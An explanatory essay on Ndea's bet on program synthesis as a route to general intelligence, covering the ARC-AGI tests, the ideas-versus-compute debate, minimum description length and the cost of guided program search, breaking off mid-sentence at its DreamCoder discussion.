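# Ndea and other ventures betting on program synthesis as the route to general intelligence

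## Program synthesis and the question of ideas versus compute

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a computer program that meets a specification. The specification may be a logical formula or an English sentence, but often it is only a few example inputs paired with the outputs the program should produce. The field is decades old, and most of its practical successes are modest. The best known is probably Flash Fill in Microsoft Excel, which works out a text-editing rule from one or two completed cells.

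Several small companies now stake much more on program synthesis. Ndea, a lab that the AI researcher François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced in January 2025, is developing systems that use neural networks to help search for short programs. Its founders expect this to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can learn. The largest AI companies owe much of their progress to bigger neural networks, more data and more computing power (compute). So the bet on program synthesis is also a bet about what holds AI back. A small lab with the right idea could overtake everyone else if good ideas are scarce, but probably not if compute is.

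### Finding a program from two examples

The puzzle below uses grids of nine cells. A dot stands for a black cell, B for blue and R for red. Two examples follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply it to fill in the last grid.

```
     example 1            example 2              test
   in       out         in       out         in       out
  B . .    . . R       B B .    . R R       . B .    ? ? ?
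  B B .    . R R       B . .    . . R       B . .    ? ? ?
  B . .    . . R       . . .    . . .       B . .    ? ? ?
```

Suppose the solver has a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose built-in operations suit one kind of problem. This one has four operations, or primitives: `mirror_lr` swaps left and right, `mirror_tb` swaps top and bottom, `half_turn` rotates the grid by 180 degrees, and `blue_to_red` recolours the blue cells. A program is a list of primitives to apply in order.

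The search starts with the four one-step programs. All of them fail, because the rule both moves the shape and changes its colour. Next come sixteen two-step programs. One of these, `half_turn` then `blue_to_red`, gets example 1 exactly right, since that shape looks the same upside down. On example 2 it puts the red cells in the bottom right corner when they belong at the top right, so the search throws it out. The program `mirror_lr` then `blue_to_red` reproduces both outputs. On the test grid it gives:

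```
  . R .
  . . R
  . . R
```

Two examples were enough to find the rule, and anyone can read and check it. But the search can be very large, since a DSL with a hundred primitives allows ten billion five-step programs. Even so, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first public contest on such puzzles, in 2020, used brute-force search over a library of hand-made primitives.

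A neural network has no list of steps to search through. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, anywhere from thousands to trillions of them, and training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The training software runs the network on an example, measures the error *L*, works out how *L* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

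$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the size of the step, and the software repeats the procedure many thousands of times. This takes little compute because the derivative gives the direction to move every weight at once. A program search has no derivative to follow from `half_turn` to `mirror_lr`, so it has to try one and then the other. But two examples barely constrain a network's weights, because countless settings fit both examples and produce different outputs for the test grid.

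Chollet drew the same contrast in 2024 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said gradient descent needs little compute but a lot of data, while program search needs little data but a lot of compute. He wants to combine them in a program search that uses a neural network to suggest which piece to try next (search guidance). In the version The Decoder describes, the system also keeps a growing library of reusable parts.

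The two approaches already overlap, because large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, can also write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system in which LLM agents write and test candidate programs for grid puzzles, and another agent inspects and revises the answers. This is program synthesis by any ordinary definition, with the LLM guiding the search. One can therefore be enthusiastic about program synthesis and still think that AI needs enormous compute. The dispute is over how large the rest of the system has to be.

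### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests on unfamiliar puzzles that Chollet began in 2019 and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Knoop co-founded, now maintains. Version 1 has the format of the example above, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, usually with two to five demonstrations. Each task has its own rule, often a single one such as "objects fall down". Solvers need only what psychologists call core knowledge: objects, counting, symmetry and simple geometry. The test's weakness is that nearly half of it might be solvable by computation without much insight. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the hidden tasks in the 2020 contest were each solved by at least one entry, mostly with variants of brute-force program search.

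Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines rules. In one task the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape. In other tasks, each step depends on the result of the one before, or the rule changes with some feature of the grid. Ordinary people can still do them. Chollet and colleagues kept only tasks that at least two testers had solved, and put the average time at 2.7 minutes. The Foundation's later paper puts it at about five minutes, so the timings are rough. That paper gives thirty seconds for version 1.

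Version 3, launched in March 2026, replaces still puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid and gives no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. If the human reference player finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above the score for matching the human. A system that takes a hundred actions where the person took ten gets 1%. The Foundation does not count reasoning steps or tool calls inside the system as actions, so a system can compute for an hour between moves without lowering its score. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) expects a fourth version, which will test the invention of new ideas, in early 2027.

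Behind all the versions lies a definition from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. ARC Prize shortens this to "learning efficiency" and defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Without its refinements, the formula is an average over some range of tasks:

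$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks}} \left[ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

Priors are what the system has built in, experience is what it has seen, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from that experience. In the grid example, the experience is two pairs of grids. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how well solvers can reuse the rules they infer, applies the definition the same way, with the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill. The priors are the four primitives, which somebody picked because they suited the puzzle. A solver with one ready-made primitive for "mirror and turn red" would reach the same skill but deserve almost no credit for it.

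The formula does not include compute, so a program search that needs two examples and a year on a supercomputer counts as an efficient learner. A high score on ARC-AGI can therefore reflect good learning without showing that the learning took little compute.

The experience term is also hard to measure. Chollet told Patel that the best neural solver of the time had trained on millions of generated ARC puzzles, whereas a child does well on seeing one for the first time. The Foundation suspects that the most capable commercial models have had similar practice, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison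 of rival definitions of AGI, raises a different concern, that testing a definition only through abstract puzzles may end up measuring a talent for such puzzles. The games in version 3 partly address this.

### Two claims in one slogan

"AI is bottlenecked on insight" combines two claims. The sufficiency claim is that a new idea would produce general intelligence with compute that a small lab can afford. The necessity claim is that without a new idea, no amount of compute that anyone could realistically build will produce it. Either, both or neither could be true.

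| | More compute with present ideas would be enough | More compute with present ideas would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| **A new idea would work with modest compute** | Two routes are open | AI is bottlenecked on insight |
| **No new idea would work with modest compute** | AI is bottlenecked on compute | AI needs new ideas and large compute together |

Chollet stated the necessity claim directly when he told Patel that scaling up deep learning will not lead to AGI. ARC Prize (2025) came close to stating it when it presented version 2 as highlighting gaps in ability that do not close just because models get larger. The decision to found a small lab implies the sufficiency claim.

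If Ndea or a similar venture built a general system on a small budget, it would prove the sufficiency claim, since one working example is enough. It would add almost no support for the necessity claim, which says that every larger model built by present methods must fall short, because the large labs might have been a year from the same result. Direct evidence for necessity has to come from a long period of large-scale training in which developers multiply compute and some important ability fails to improve. If a large lab instead reached AGI by scaling present methods, the necessity claim would be false, but the sufficiency claim could still be true, because there might be a low-budget route that nobody had found.

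In its strict form, the compute-limited view holds that known methods would reach general intelligence given enough compute, and that no idea within reach would get there with little compute. The known methods are larger networks, more data, more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and longer reasoning before each answer. Few people seem to hold exactly this view. The optimists whose case Patel put to Chollet granted that scaling alone is not enough. They thought a model must also reason deliberately when asked a question, but that this would be fairly easy to add because a large trained model already contains a rich library of representations to reason with. Chollet replied that the library is useful but is the easy part, and that the reasoning architecture is the hard part. Both sides expected an addition to the plain scaled-up model, but they disagreed about how hard it would be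 to find and how much it would depend on the underlying model.

Later results on ARC-AGI-1 partly support both sides. Chollet and colleagues report that developers scaled up base LLMs more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method stayed around 34%. The necessity claim predicts this kind of plateau. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored as high as 88%. Chollet had told Patel that year that he doubted an LLM would reach 80% within a year. A new idea did end the plateau, which supports Chollet's view, but a large lab supplied the idea and added it to a large model at great expense, much as Patel's optimists had expected.

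On the mixed view, this pattern is normal because ideas and compute multiply each other. A simple version defines effective compute as *A* × *C*, where *C* is the physical computation and *A* is how much current methods get out of each unit of it. Doubling either has the same effect. Patel gave the example of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which he said matched the previous year's GPT-4 at an output price 57 times lower, though price is only a rough proxy for compute. If the multiplication holds, neither ideas nor compute matters more in general, and the useful question is which currently costs less to increase. A small lab with a thousandth of a rival's compute would also need methods a thousand times better to match it, and would fall behind again once the rival applied those methods to its much larger *C*. A stronger mixed view, shown in the bottom right of the table, holds that some ideas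 have no effect until the system is large.

A further difficulty with the necessity claim is that it depends on what counts as the new idea. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, Greg Kamradt reported that this large general-purpose model had come close to a perfect score under one of two test set-ups. He also reported that it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as compact logical rules, in its own shorthand, which he likened to a DSL. If the necessity claim means that engineers must build a symbolic search into the system by hand, this result counts heavily against it, at least for games of this kind. If it means only that symbolic modelling has to happen somewhere, the result is consistent with it, but then a scaled-up neural network can meet the requirement by itself and the claim no longer favours a small lab.

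### Which compute?

"Modest compute" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the compute used to set a model's weights (training compute), to solve the test tasks (run-time compute), or to find the method, including failed versions (experimental compute).

These can differ enormously for the same result. The o3 preview cost an estimated $200 per puzzle in run-time compute for a score of 76%, and an estimated $20,000 per puzzle, a hundred times as much, for 88%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. Experimental compute is the hardest to estimate, because people usually publish the cost of the run that worked. The 2026 ARC contests give a hint of its size. Faisal counts 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams. If each entry ran for an hour, they would have kept one machine busy for eleven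 years, not counting the trials that teams ran on their own hardware.

A venture can also draw on inherited compute, the computation someone else used to train a model that the venture then reuses. Frieder's entry to the ARC-AGI-2 contest ran for twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors (GPUs), a budget within reach of a student. It ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open LLM with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed and trained further but did not build from scratch. The practice is common. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists three entries to the ARC-AGI-3 contest that had one GPU and nine hours each, and all three use an open model from the Qwen or Gemma families. Such entries show that a clever method can get a lot out of a large model on cheap hardware. They are weak support for the sufficiency claim because the large model still needed a large training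 run, which someone else paid for.

A cleaner case is *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, in which Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU. Vakde used gradient descent throughout, so program search is not the only low-cost approach. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program-search solver with no neural network, which needs about thirty seconds on an ordinary processor per puzzle. It requires no training compute because it relies on hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge. Yet Case and Danger acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude models helped with the code and the research, so developing the method still depended indirectly on the compute used to train those models. The same is true of almost any small lab that uses AI assistants in 2026.

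## The founding, research programme and published results of Ndea

Ndea, with about fifteen people and reportedly tens of millions of dollars, is the kind of lab the sufficiency claim refers to. Its founders argued for its approach before they announced the lab. In October 2024, after a tour of more than a dozen American universities, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning would not beat the ARC tests by itself. Chollet had put forward a version of the idea earlier, in *The Future of Deep Learning*, a 2017 essay listed on his website, which predicted a blend of formal modules for reasoning and neural modules for intuition. In 2016, he co-wrote DeepMath, a paper on neural networks that choose which known facts an automatic theorem prover should try.

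### The founders and their claims

Chollet announced Ndea on X on 15 January 2025. He had recently left Google after ten years and was best known for creating Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. Knoop had co-founded Zapier, whose software connects other companies' apps and automates routine work between them. According to SiliconANGLE's *François Chollet reveals he's leading a new startup* (2025), Knoop gave up his post as Zapier's head of AI but stayed on its board.

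The name Ndea is "idea" with an n. The founders trace it to two Greek words, *ennoia* (intuitive understanding), which stands for deep learning, and *dianoia* (logical reasoning), which stands for program synthesis. In *Ndea*, the company's profile on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, they also call the lab a factory for inventing and commercialising "N ideas".

In its founding statement, Ndea argued that deep learning only reproduces the knowledge and abstractions in its training data, so it does well at known tasks and fails at open-ended ones. Program synthesis instead searches for programs that "perfectly explain observed data", and needs only a few examples. The criticism of deep learning was easier to defend in January 2025 than it is now, after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though that was under only one of two set-ups. The word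 "perfectly" is also awkward for a company that wants to do science. A program can reproduce a coloured grid exactly, but laboratory measurements contain noise, and a program that reproduces all of it has not learned anything useful.

Ndea compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two consumer graphics cards. That is an encouraging precedent for a small lab, but their method, gradient descent through many layers, was decades old. What had changed was the supply of labelled images and cheap processors. Chollet made a similar point in a June 2025 talk, attributing the breakthroughs of the 2010s largely to falling computing costs, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*. So if program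 synthesis is where deep learning was in 2012, its progress may depend as much on compute as on a new idea.

Ndea was also founded on the claim that program synthesis matters as much as deep learning. It acknowledged that every frontier lab was starting to explore program synthesis, but said most of them saw it as a small component of AGI. The disagreement is therefore about how much program synthesis matters, which is hard to settle without examining the components of working systems.

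In their statement, the founders put their chance of success at "low, but not zero". The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* quotes Chollet at the launch as seeing "a small but real chance" of building AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving, with no bottleneck in sight.

Ndea wants to compress the next hundred years of scientific progress into fifty, or perhaps ten. This is a change of tone for Chollet, who argued in his 2012 essay *The Singularity Is Not Coming* that scientific progress had stayed linear despite exponentially growing investment. In 2017 he called the idea of an intelligence explosion a profound misunderstanding. These positions are compatible if a better way of learning is worth more than any amount of extra resources, but then he needs to explain why this method would escape the diminishing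 returns he saw in the rest of science.

### Money and staff

At the launch, SiliconANGLE could not tell whether Ndea had raised any money. The figure now in circulation, about $43 million, is plausible but unconfirmed. A job advertisement for Ndea on the recruiting site Standout gives $43.5 million, all at the seed stage, normally a company's first substantial round. Extruct AI's *YC W26 Batch Breakdown*, a survey of 199 start-ups, calls Ndea a "43M AGI lab" but files it under LLM research, which is nearly the opposite of what it does. The jobs site Zero G Talent lists a single seed round in January 2026, with two investors. None of these figures comes from the company or an investor, and all three sites may have copied the same database.

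The staff numbers are more reliable, because Y Combinator publishes them itself. It lists a team of 15 and a founding date of 2024, and places Ndea in the Winter 2026 batch of its start-up programme, about a year after the company became publicly known.

The same job advertisement lists a salary of $175,000 to $250,000 a year, plus 0.1% to 0.2% of the company, for remote work. If all fifteen people earned the top salary, the payroll would be $3.75 million a year, or about $11 million over three years. The remaining $32 million could rent roughly 600 high-end GPUs for those three years, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and no other expenses. That is far more than most contest entrants have and enough to train respectable models, but the largest AI companies run hundreds of thousands of such chips. Ndea can therefore afford many failed experiments, but it can't afford to run a method that only starts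 to work at the scale of the largest labs.

### From guided search to symbolic descent

In the June 2025 talk, Chollet said a neural network would first fill the library for his guided search with reusable abstractions extracted from massive datasets. The system would later add any useful new piece from its own solutions. In the grid puzzle, it might save `mirror_lr` followed by `blue_to_red` as a single primitive, so a later puzzle that used both would take one step rather than two. But every addition also gives the search more to choose from.

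A system like this could learn a new task from two examples but still have needed "massive datasets" and a great deal of compute to build its first library. The data efficiency that Ndea advertises would then apply to each new task, but not to the system as a whole.

Learned guidance was still part of the programme a year after the launch. In February 2026 Ndea advertised for technical staff in search guidance, to train models that make "structured search more efficient and reliable". Chollet later described a more radical aim in a Y Combinator podcast interview, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). In an extract posted by Ndea, he says the lab wants to create "a new branch of machine learning" that could substitute for deep learning, and he calls the method symbolic descent.

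In deep learning, engineers choose the form of the model in advance and gradient descent adjusts its weights. Ndea wants the model to be a short piece of symbolic code, and wants to find the shortest one that explains the data. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the interview, connects this with the principle of minimum description length. The aim is to find the program *P* with the smallest total:

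$$\text{description length} = \text{bits to write } P \; + \; \text{bits to list what } P \text{ gets wrong}$$

The second term handles noise. A program may leave some data unexplained if explaining it would take too much extra code, so this is a better target for science than a perfect fit.

Gradient descent cannot minimise this total, so Chollet uses the term "symbolic descent" for whatever method will. Summify's account of the interview gives the goal but not the procedure. The word "descent" suggests a search that improves a program a little at each step, and the grid puzzle shows how useful that would be. The table below is an illustration, not Ndea's algorithm. It shows how many of the eighteen output cells in the two examples each program gets wrong.

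| Program | Wrong cells out of 18 |
|---|---|
| no change | 12 |
| `mirror_lr` | 7 |
| `half_turn` | 9 |
| `blue_to_red` | 10 |
| `mirror_tb` | 13 |
| `mirror_lr`, then `blue_to_red` | 0 |

A search that keeps the best first step and then tries the four possible second steps finds the answer within eight attempts, while trying every program of one or two steps could take twenty. With a hundred primitives and five steps, the same method would need 500 attempts rather than ten billion.

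The error count can be misleading. `mirror_tb` leaves more errors than doing nothing, yet a correct program can start with it (`mirror_tb`, `half_turn`, `blue_to_red`). The problem is much worse in richer languages, where changing one operation can turn a nearly correct program into nonsense, and a program built on entirely the wrong idea can produce a nearly correct output. If Ndea has found a score that falls steadily on the way to the right program for many kinds of problem, that would be a major discovery. If it hasn't, symbolic descent may be no more than guided search.

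It is unclear how a substitute for deep learning fits with the founding claim that deep learning and program synthesis are equally important. The most natural reading is that Ndea still uses neural networks to search for models, but the models it finds are symbolic. This would explain why Ndea was hiring deep learning specialists a few weeks before the interview. Chollet also distinguishes the project from coding agents, which use LLMs to write software for people. According to Summify, Ndea is replacing the foundations of machine learning rather than building on top of an LLM, and hopes for models that need less training data, cost less to run and generalise better.

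### Odds, dates and lines of code

In the interview, Chollet also reportedly put the odds of success at 10% to 15%, expected AGI around 2030, and suggested that its core might fit in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. These versions of the claims come from Summify, whose software is not very accurate. It spells the company's name "NDIA" throughout and gives the AGI forecast as both "by 2030" and "as early as 2030", which are quite different predictions. Y Combinator's own episode notes include the headings "AGI by 2030?" and "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?", so the interview did cover those two subjects, but the headings don't show what Chollet said about them. The notes don't mention the odds, so that figure is best read as a rough report of a remark.

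Taken at face value, the odds and the date fit together oddly. Someone who expects AGI around 2030 but gives his own approach at most a 15% chance must expect somebody else to build it, quite possibly by extending the methods that Ndea's founding statement rejected. The two estimates would fit better if the large labs adopted program synthesis themselves, or if the odds referred only to early success (Summify's phrase is "immediate success").

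A third possibility is that Chollet has moderated his view. Summify reports him as arguing that scaling LLMs is producing progress but is "not necessarily optimal". This is much weaker than the claim that a new idea is necessary, because scaling could still reach AGI, only less efficiently than with the new idea. But another heading in the episode notes is "Why Deep Learning Hits a Wall", so he may still hold the stronger view.

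The 10,000 lines should be compared with the code that trains and runs an LLM, which can be even shorter, rather than with the LLM's weights. In Summify's account, Chollet's short program would operate on a large knowledge base, which corresponds to the weights. At forty characters a line, the program would take up about 400 kilobytes. The 176 billion weights of the open model in Frieder's contest entry would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly a million times as much, but this difference doesn't support the sufficiency claim because it leaves out the knowledge base. Chollet could be right about the code even if filling the knowledge base took an enormous amount of compute.

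### The founders' other organisation

Chollet and Knoop also oversee the main test of their own thesis. They created the ARC Prize contest in 2024 and expanded it into a nonprofit foundation in 2025, according to a profile by AI Engineer. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists both as board members affiliated with Ndea. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, runs it and also sits on the board. Y Combinator's *ARC Prize Foundation* lists a team of four and shows that the foundation was in the same Winter 2026 batch as Ndea, with the same Y Combinator partner.

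The founders do not hide any of this, and the foundation describes itself as independent. When it announced its first donations from AI labs in November 2025, ARC Prize (2025) stated that the money would not influence testing or the verification of scores. This promise covers donors but not board members who have their own AI company. The foundation also offers selected donors a place in advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, so Ndea's founders are not the only interested parties who may have a say in the tests.

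Low LLM scores help make the case for Ndea, which gives its founders a possible conflict of interest. The foundation's conduct is fairly reassuring. It reported the o3 preview's jump on version 1 and GPT-6 Astra's result on version 3, both of which made Ndea's case harder to argue.

There is more room for bias in how the founders interpret the scores. In June 2025, The Decoder reported that leading models scored between 0% and 2% on version 2, far behind people. By March 2026, according to Summify, Chollet regarded version 2 as saturated. He credited systems trained in loops where software can check the answers, and thought they could become more useful without necessarily becoming smarter. He reportedly expects AGI to arrive around version 6 or 7. He may be right, and a test designer should replace a test once heavy practice can beat it. But the distinction between useful and smart is central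 to Ndea's case, so Chollet is not the ideal person to judge whether a rival's model is smarter or only more useful.

### What Ndea has released

Ndea's posts from the first half of 2026 are mostly interviews, including those in its podcast series *Abstract Synthesis*, along with a job advertisement. They include no benchmark scores or technical report on symbolic descent, and they announce no code release or product. The February advertisement invited applicants to work on "the most advanced program synthesis system", but no published measurement supports that description.

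The podcast gives some idea of the lab's interests. Kevin Ellis of Cornell discussed DreamCoder, a system that builds a library of program parts as it solves problems, much like the library in Chollet's talk. Another guest presented PoE-World, which models how an environment behaves by combining many small programs. Stephen Muggleton talked about inductive logic programming, the field he founded, in which a system learns logical rules from examples. These results came from outside Ndea, which may or may not be using them.

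In one episode, Céline Hocquette, whom Ndea names as one of its researchers, discussed *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis*, a paper on making symbolic learning more efficient by changing how a problem is represented. In the grid puzzle, for instance, a solver could break each grid into facts about single cells and look for a rule that connects the input facts to the output facts. It would find that a blue cell in row *r* and column *c* gives a red cell in row *r* and column 4 − *c*, which covers both examples without a ready-made mirror operation. Ndea presented the paper as a podcast topic, not as a result of its own research.

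Chollet's website lists no Ndea paper either. This is weak evidence, because the list also leaves out *On the Measure of Intelligence* and his 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2.

A private lab can have good reasons for not sharing results. If Ndea found an efficient and general method, publishing it would help rivals with far more compute. A high ARC-AGI score would also be awkward, since two board members of the organisation behind the test would be announcing their own company's success on it. But a start-up that is hiring and raising money gains a lot from a striking demonstration, and it can show a result on somebody else's test without revealing its method. The lack of results should therefore lower one's confidence somewhat.

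How much depends on how often a lab on the right track would stay silent for this long. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Ndea started with a 12% chance of success. Suppose also that a lab bound to succeed would have shown nothing after nearly two years in 60% of cases, and a lab bound to fail in 80%. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success given the silence is:

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.6}{0.12 \times 0.6 + 0.88 \times 0.8} \approx 0.09$$

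The chance drops only slightly, from 12% to 9%. If only 10% of successful labs would have stayed silent, it would fall below 2%. Two years is not long for basic research, so the first assumption seems closer to the truth for now, but each further year of silence would make it harder to defend.

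## How programs are found and why short ones should generalise

Ndea plans to explain data with the shortest possible program. This can lead to general intelligence only if short programs usually give the right answer on new inputs, and if a small lab can afford the compute needed to find them. There is a good mathematical argument for the first condition, but it is weakest when there are few examples, which is the case Ndea cares about most. The second condition is harder to meet, because the compute needed for a search grows exponentially with the length of the program.

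### Why compression is evidence

The aim comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen began to develop in 1978. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the fact that any regularity in data lets one write the data down in fewer symbols. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but the shortest program that prints 10,000 coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of tosses. MDL therefore recommends the program *p* that gives the data *D* the smallest description length:

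$$L(p) + L(D \mid p)$$

The two terms are again the length of the program and the bits needed to correct what it gets wrong.

Suppose a puzzle has three demonstrations, and each output is a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours. One cell takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the three outputs take about 1,000 bits to write out cell by cell. The inputs add no bits because the program is given them. If a 100-bit program produces the outputs exactly, the second term is zero and the program has compressed the outputs tenfold.

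If the program gets one of the 300 cells wrong, a correction must specify the cell (8.2 bits) and its true colour (3.2 bits). Extra code to fix that cell is worth adding only if it takes fewer than about 11 bits. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) counts bits for wrongly predicted cells in a similar way.

A tenfold compression is very unlikely to be an accident. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of three output grids but only about 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, so the chance that randomly coloured grids have a program that short is at most about one in 2⁹⁰⁰. A program that simply stores the grids could be written for any set of three, but it needs slightly more than 1,000 bits and can't produce an output for a fourth input.

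However, a program can capture some real regularity and still be wrong. In the nine-cell puzzle, `half_turn` then `blue_to_red` reproduced the first example only because that shape was symmetrical. More generally, a program that fails on half of all inputs has a one-in-eight chance of passing three independent examples, and 2¹⁰⁰ programs include a great many bad ones. To be 95% sure that no 100-bit program with an error rate above 10% passes all *m* examples, one needs

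$$2^{100} \times 0.9^{m} \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad m \ge 687$$

An ARC puzzle has about three examples. The cells of one grid tend to be right or wrong together, so the puzzle's 300 output cells don't count as 300 separate examples.

The calculation would be the same for any list of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates drawn up in advance, even if each were a million bits long. Having few candidates protects the learner from overfitting, and considering only short programs is one convenient way to have few. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, develops this point using a measure of how many different patterns a set of hypotheses can fit. The formula sin(α*x*) has only one adjustable number, yet with a suitable α it can divide arbitrarily large sets of points in any way. The formula is no longer short once the digits of α are counted.

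Sterkenburg argues that a learner who wants performance on known data to predict performance on new data must trade some fit for simplicity, even if the truth is complicated. Grünwald likewise defends MDL as a strategy for small samples, one that permits more complex models as data accumulate. But Sterkenburg's guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It also applies only within the chosen set of hypotheses, and the best hypothesis in a badly chosen set may be useless.

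Three examples are too few for such a guarantee, so the case for the shortest program also depends on assuming that the true rule is short in the solver's language. This is reasonable for ARC, whose designers restricted themselves to simple concepts. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write Python programs for ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Of the programs that reproduced every demonstration, only about 9% gave a wrong answer on the test grid. They didn't select the shortest programs, so the model's habit of writing natural-looking code presumably had much the same effect as a preference for short ones. Assuming a short rule is much riskier for unsolved scientific problems, which nobody designed to have short answers.

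### What each extra bit costs

If each step of a program is one of 50 primitives, there are 50¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ possible twelve-step programs. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) included a plain enumeration baseline that tested up to 400 million programs per task in 24 hours. At that speed, searching all the twelve-step programs would take about 1.7 billion years. If guidance left only four plausible primitives at each step, there would be 4¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ candidates, and the search would take about an hour.

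These figures can be restated as description lengths. Without guidance, choosing one primitive out of 50 takes 5.6 bits, so the program is 68 bits long. Good guidance narrows each choice to one out of four, which takes 2 bits, so the same program is only 24 bits long. Finding a program of *L* bits takes roughly 2^*L* attempts, so the 100-bit program in the grid example would need about 10³⁰ attempts.

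Doubling the compute therefore extends the search by only one bit, and multiplying it by a thousand adds fewer than two unguided steps. A better language or a better guide can save dozens of bits at once. This is probably the best theoretical argument that progress in AI depends more on ideas than on compute. The argument is incomplete, though, because the guide is usually a trained neural network, and the calculation doesn't limit how much compute its training might take.

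A search at the speed of Ellis and colleagues' baseline can finish in a day only if guidance leaves about five choices per step in a twelve-step program, or just over two in a 24-step program. Even a guide that made each attempt take a thousand times longer would reduce the total search time about ten-billion-fold if it cut 50 choices to four at each of twelve steps.

Even occasional errors by the guide can make the search miss the right program. Suppose the search considers only the guide's four choices at each step, and the right primitive is among them 95% of the time. If errors are independent, all twelve right primitives survive only 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). At 99% per step, the figure is 89%.

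A safer search postpones unlikely choices rather than discarding them. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) describes Levin tree search, which explores partial programs in order of their depth divided by their probability under the guide. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the number of partial programs explored before success is at most

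$$\frac{\text{depth of the solution}}{\text{probability of the solution}}$$

If the guide gives the right primitive a probability of 0.1% instead of 25% at one step, this limit rises 250-fold. Three such mistakes raise it about 16 million-fold.

The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. On an unfamiliar puzzle, a network may give high probability to wrong choices at several steps in a row, and Ndea says deep learning fails on unfamiliar puzzles. Program synthesis has one advantage here, because the search runs every candidate on the examples, so most bad guesses waste time without producing a wrong answer. For the bet to succeed, a small lab must be able to train a network that still guides the search usefully on problems unlike its training problems.

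### From enumeration to learned languages

Plain enumeration, which solved the nine-cell puzzle, needs no training, and the first program that fits has the fewest possible steps. A logic solver can speed up the search by ruling out many candidates at once. Fitzgerald (2020), in *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*, used one to find a three-instruction routine for manipulating bits. It found a solution in under a second and a shortest one in about a minute, but it did not solve some harder problems in the time Fitzgerald was willing to wait. The method repeatedly looks for an input on which the current candidate fails, so it needs a complete specification, which a puzzle with three examples does not provide.

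Ferré (2025) reports in *MADIL* that searches over hand-made languages on ARC often stop at a depth of three or four. One reason is that it is hard to tell from a half-finished grid whether the search is on the way to the answer. Ferré's system uses compression to judge progress. It breaks the input and output grids into parts, such as a background colour, a set of subgrids or a symmetrical pattern, and prefers the breakdowns that save the most bits. Then it looks for links between the parts.

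This gives the search a score at every step, much as the name "symbolic descent" suggests. Ferré's system can find complex models in under a minute on one processor, usually along the first path it explores. But it scored only 7% in the 2024 ARC Prize, so following the compression signal with his set of patterns was far from enough.

In neurally guided search, developers generate random programs, run them to produce examples, and train a network to predict each program from its examples. On a new task, the network gives each primitive a probability, and the search tries likely programs first. But most random programs are dull, so training on them may prepare the network poorly for real tasks.

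DreamCoder deals with this by improving the guide and the language together, in a repeating cycle:

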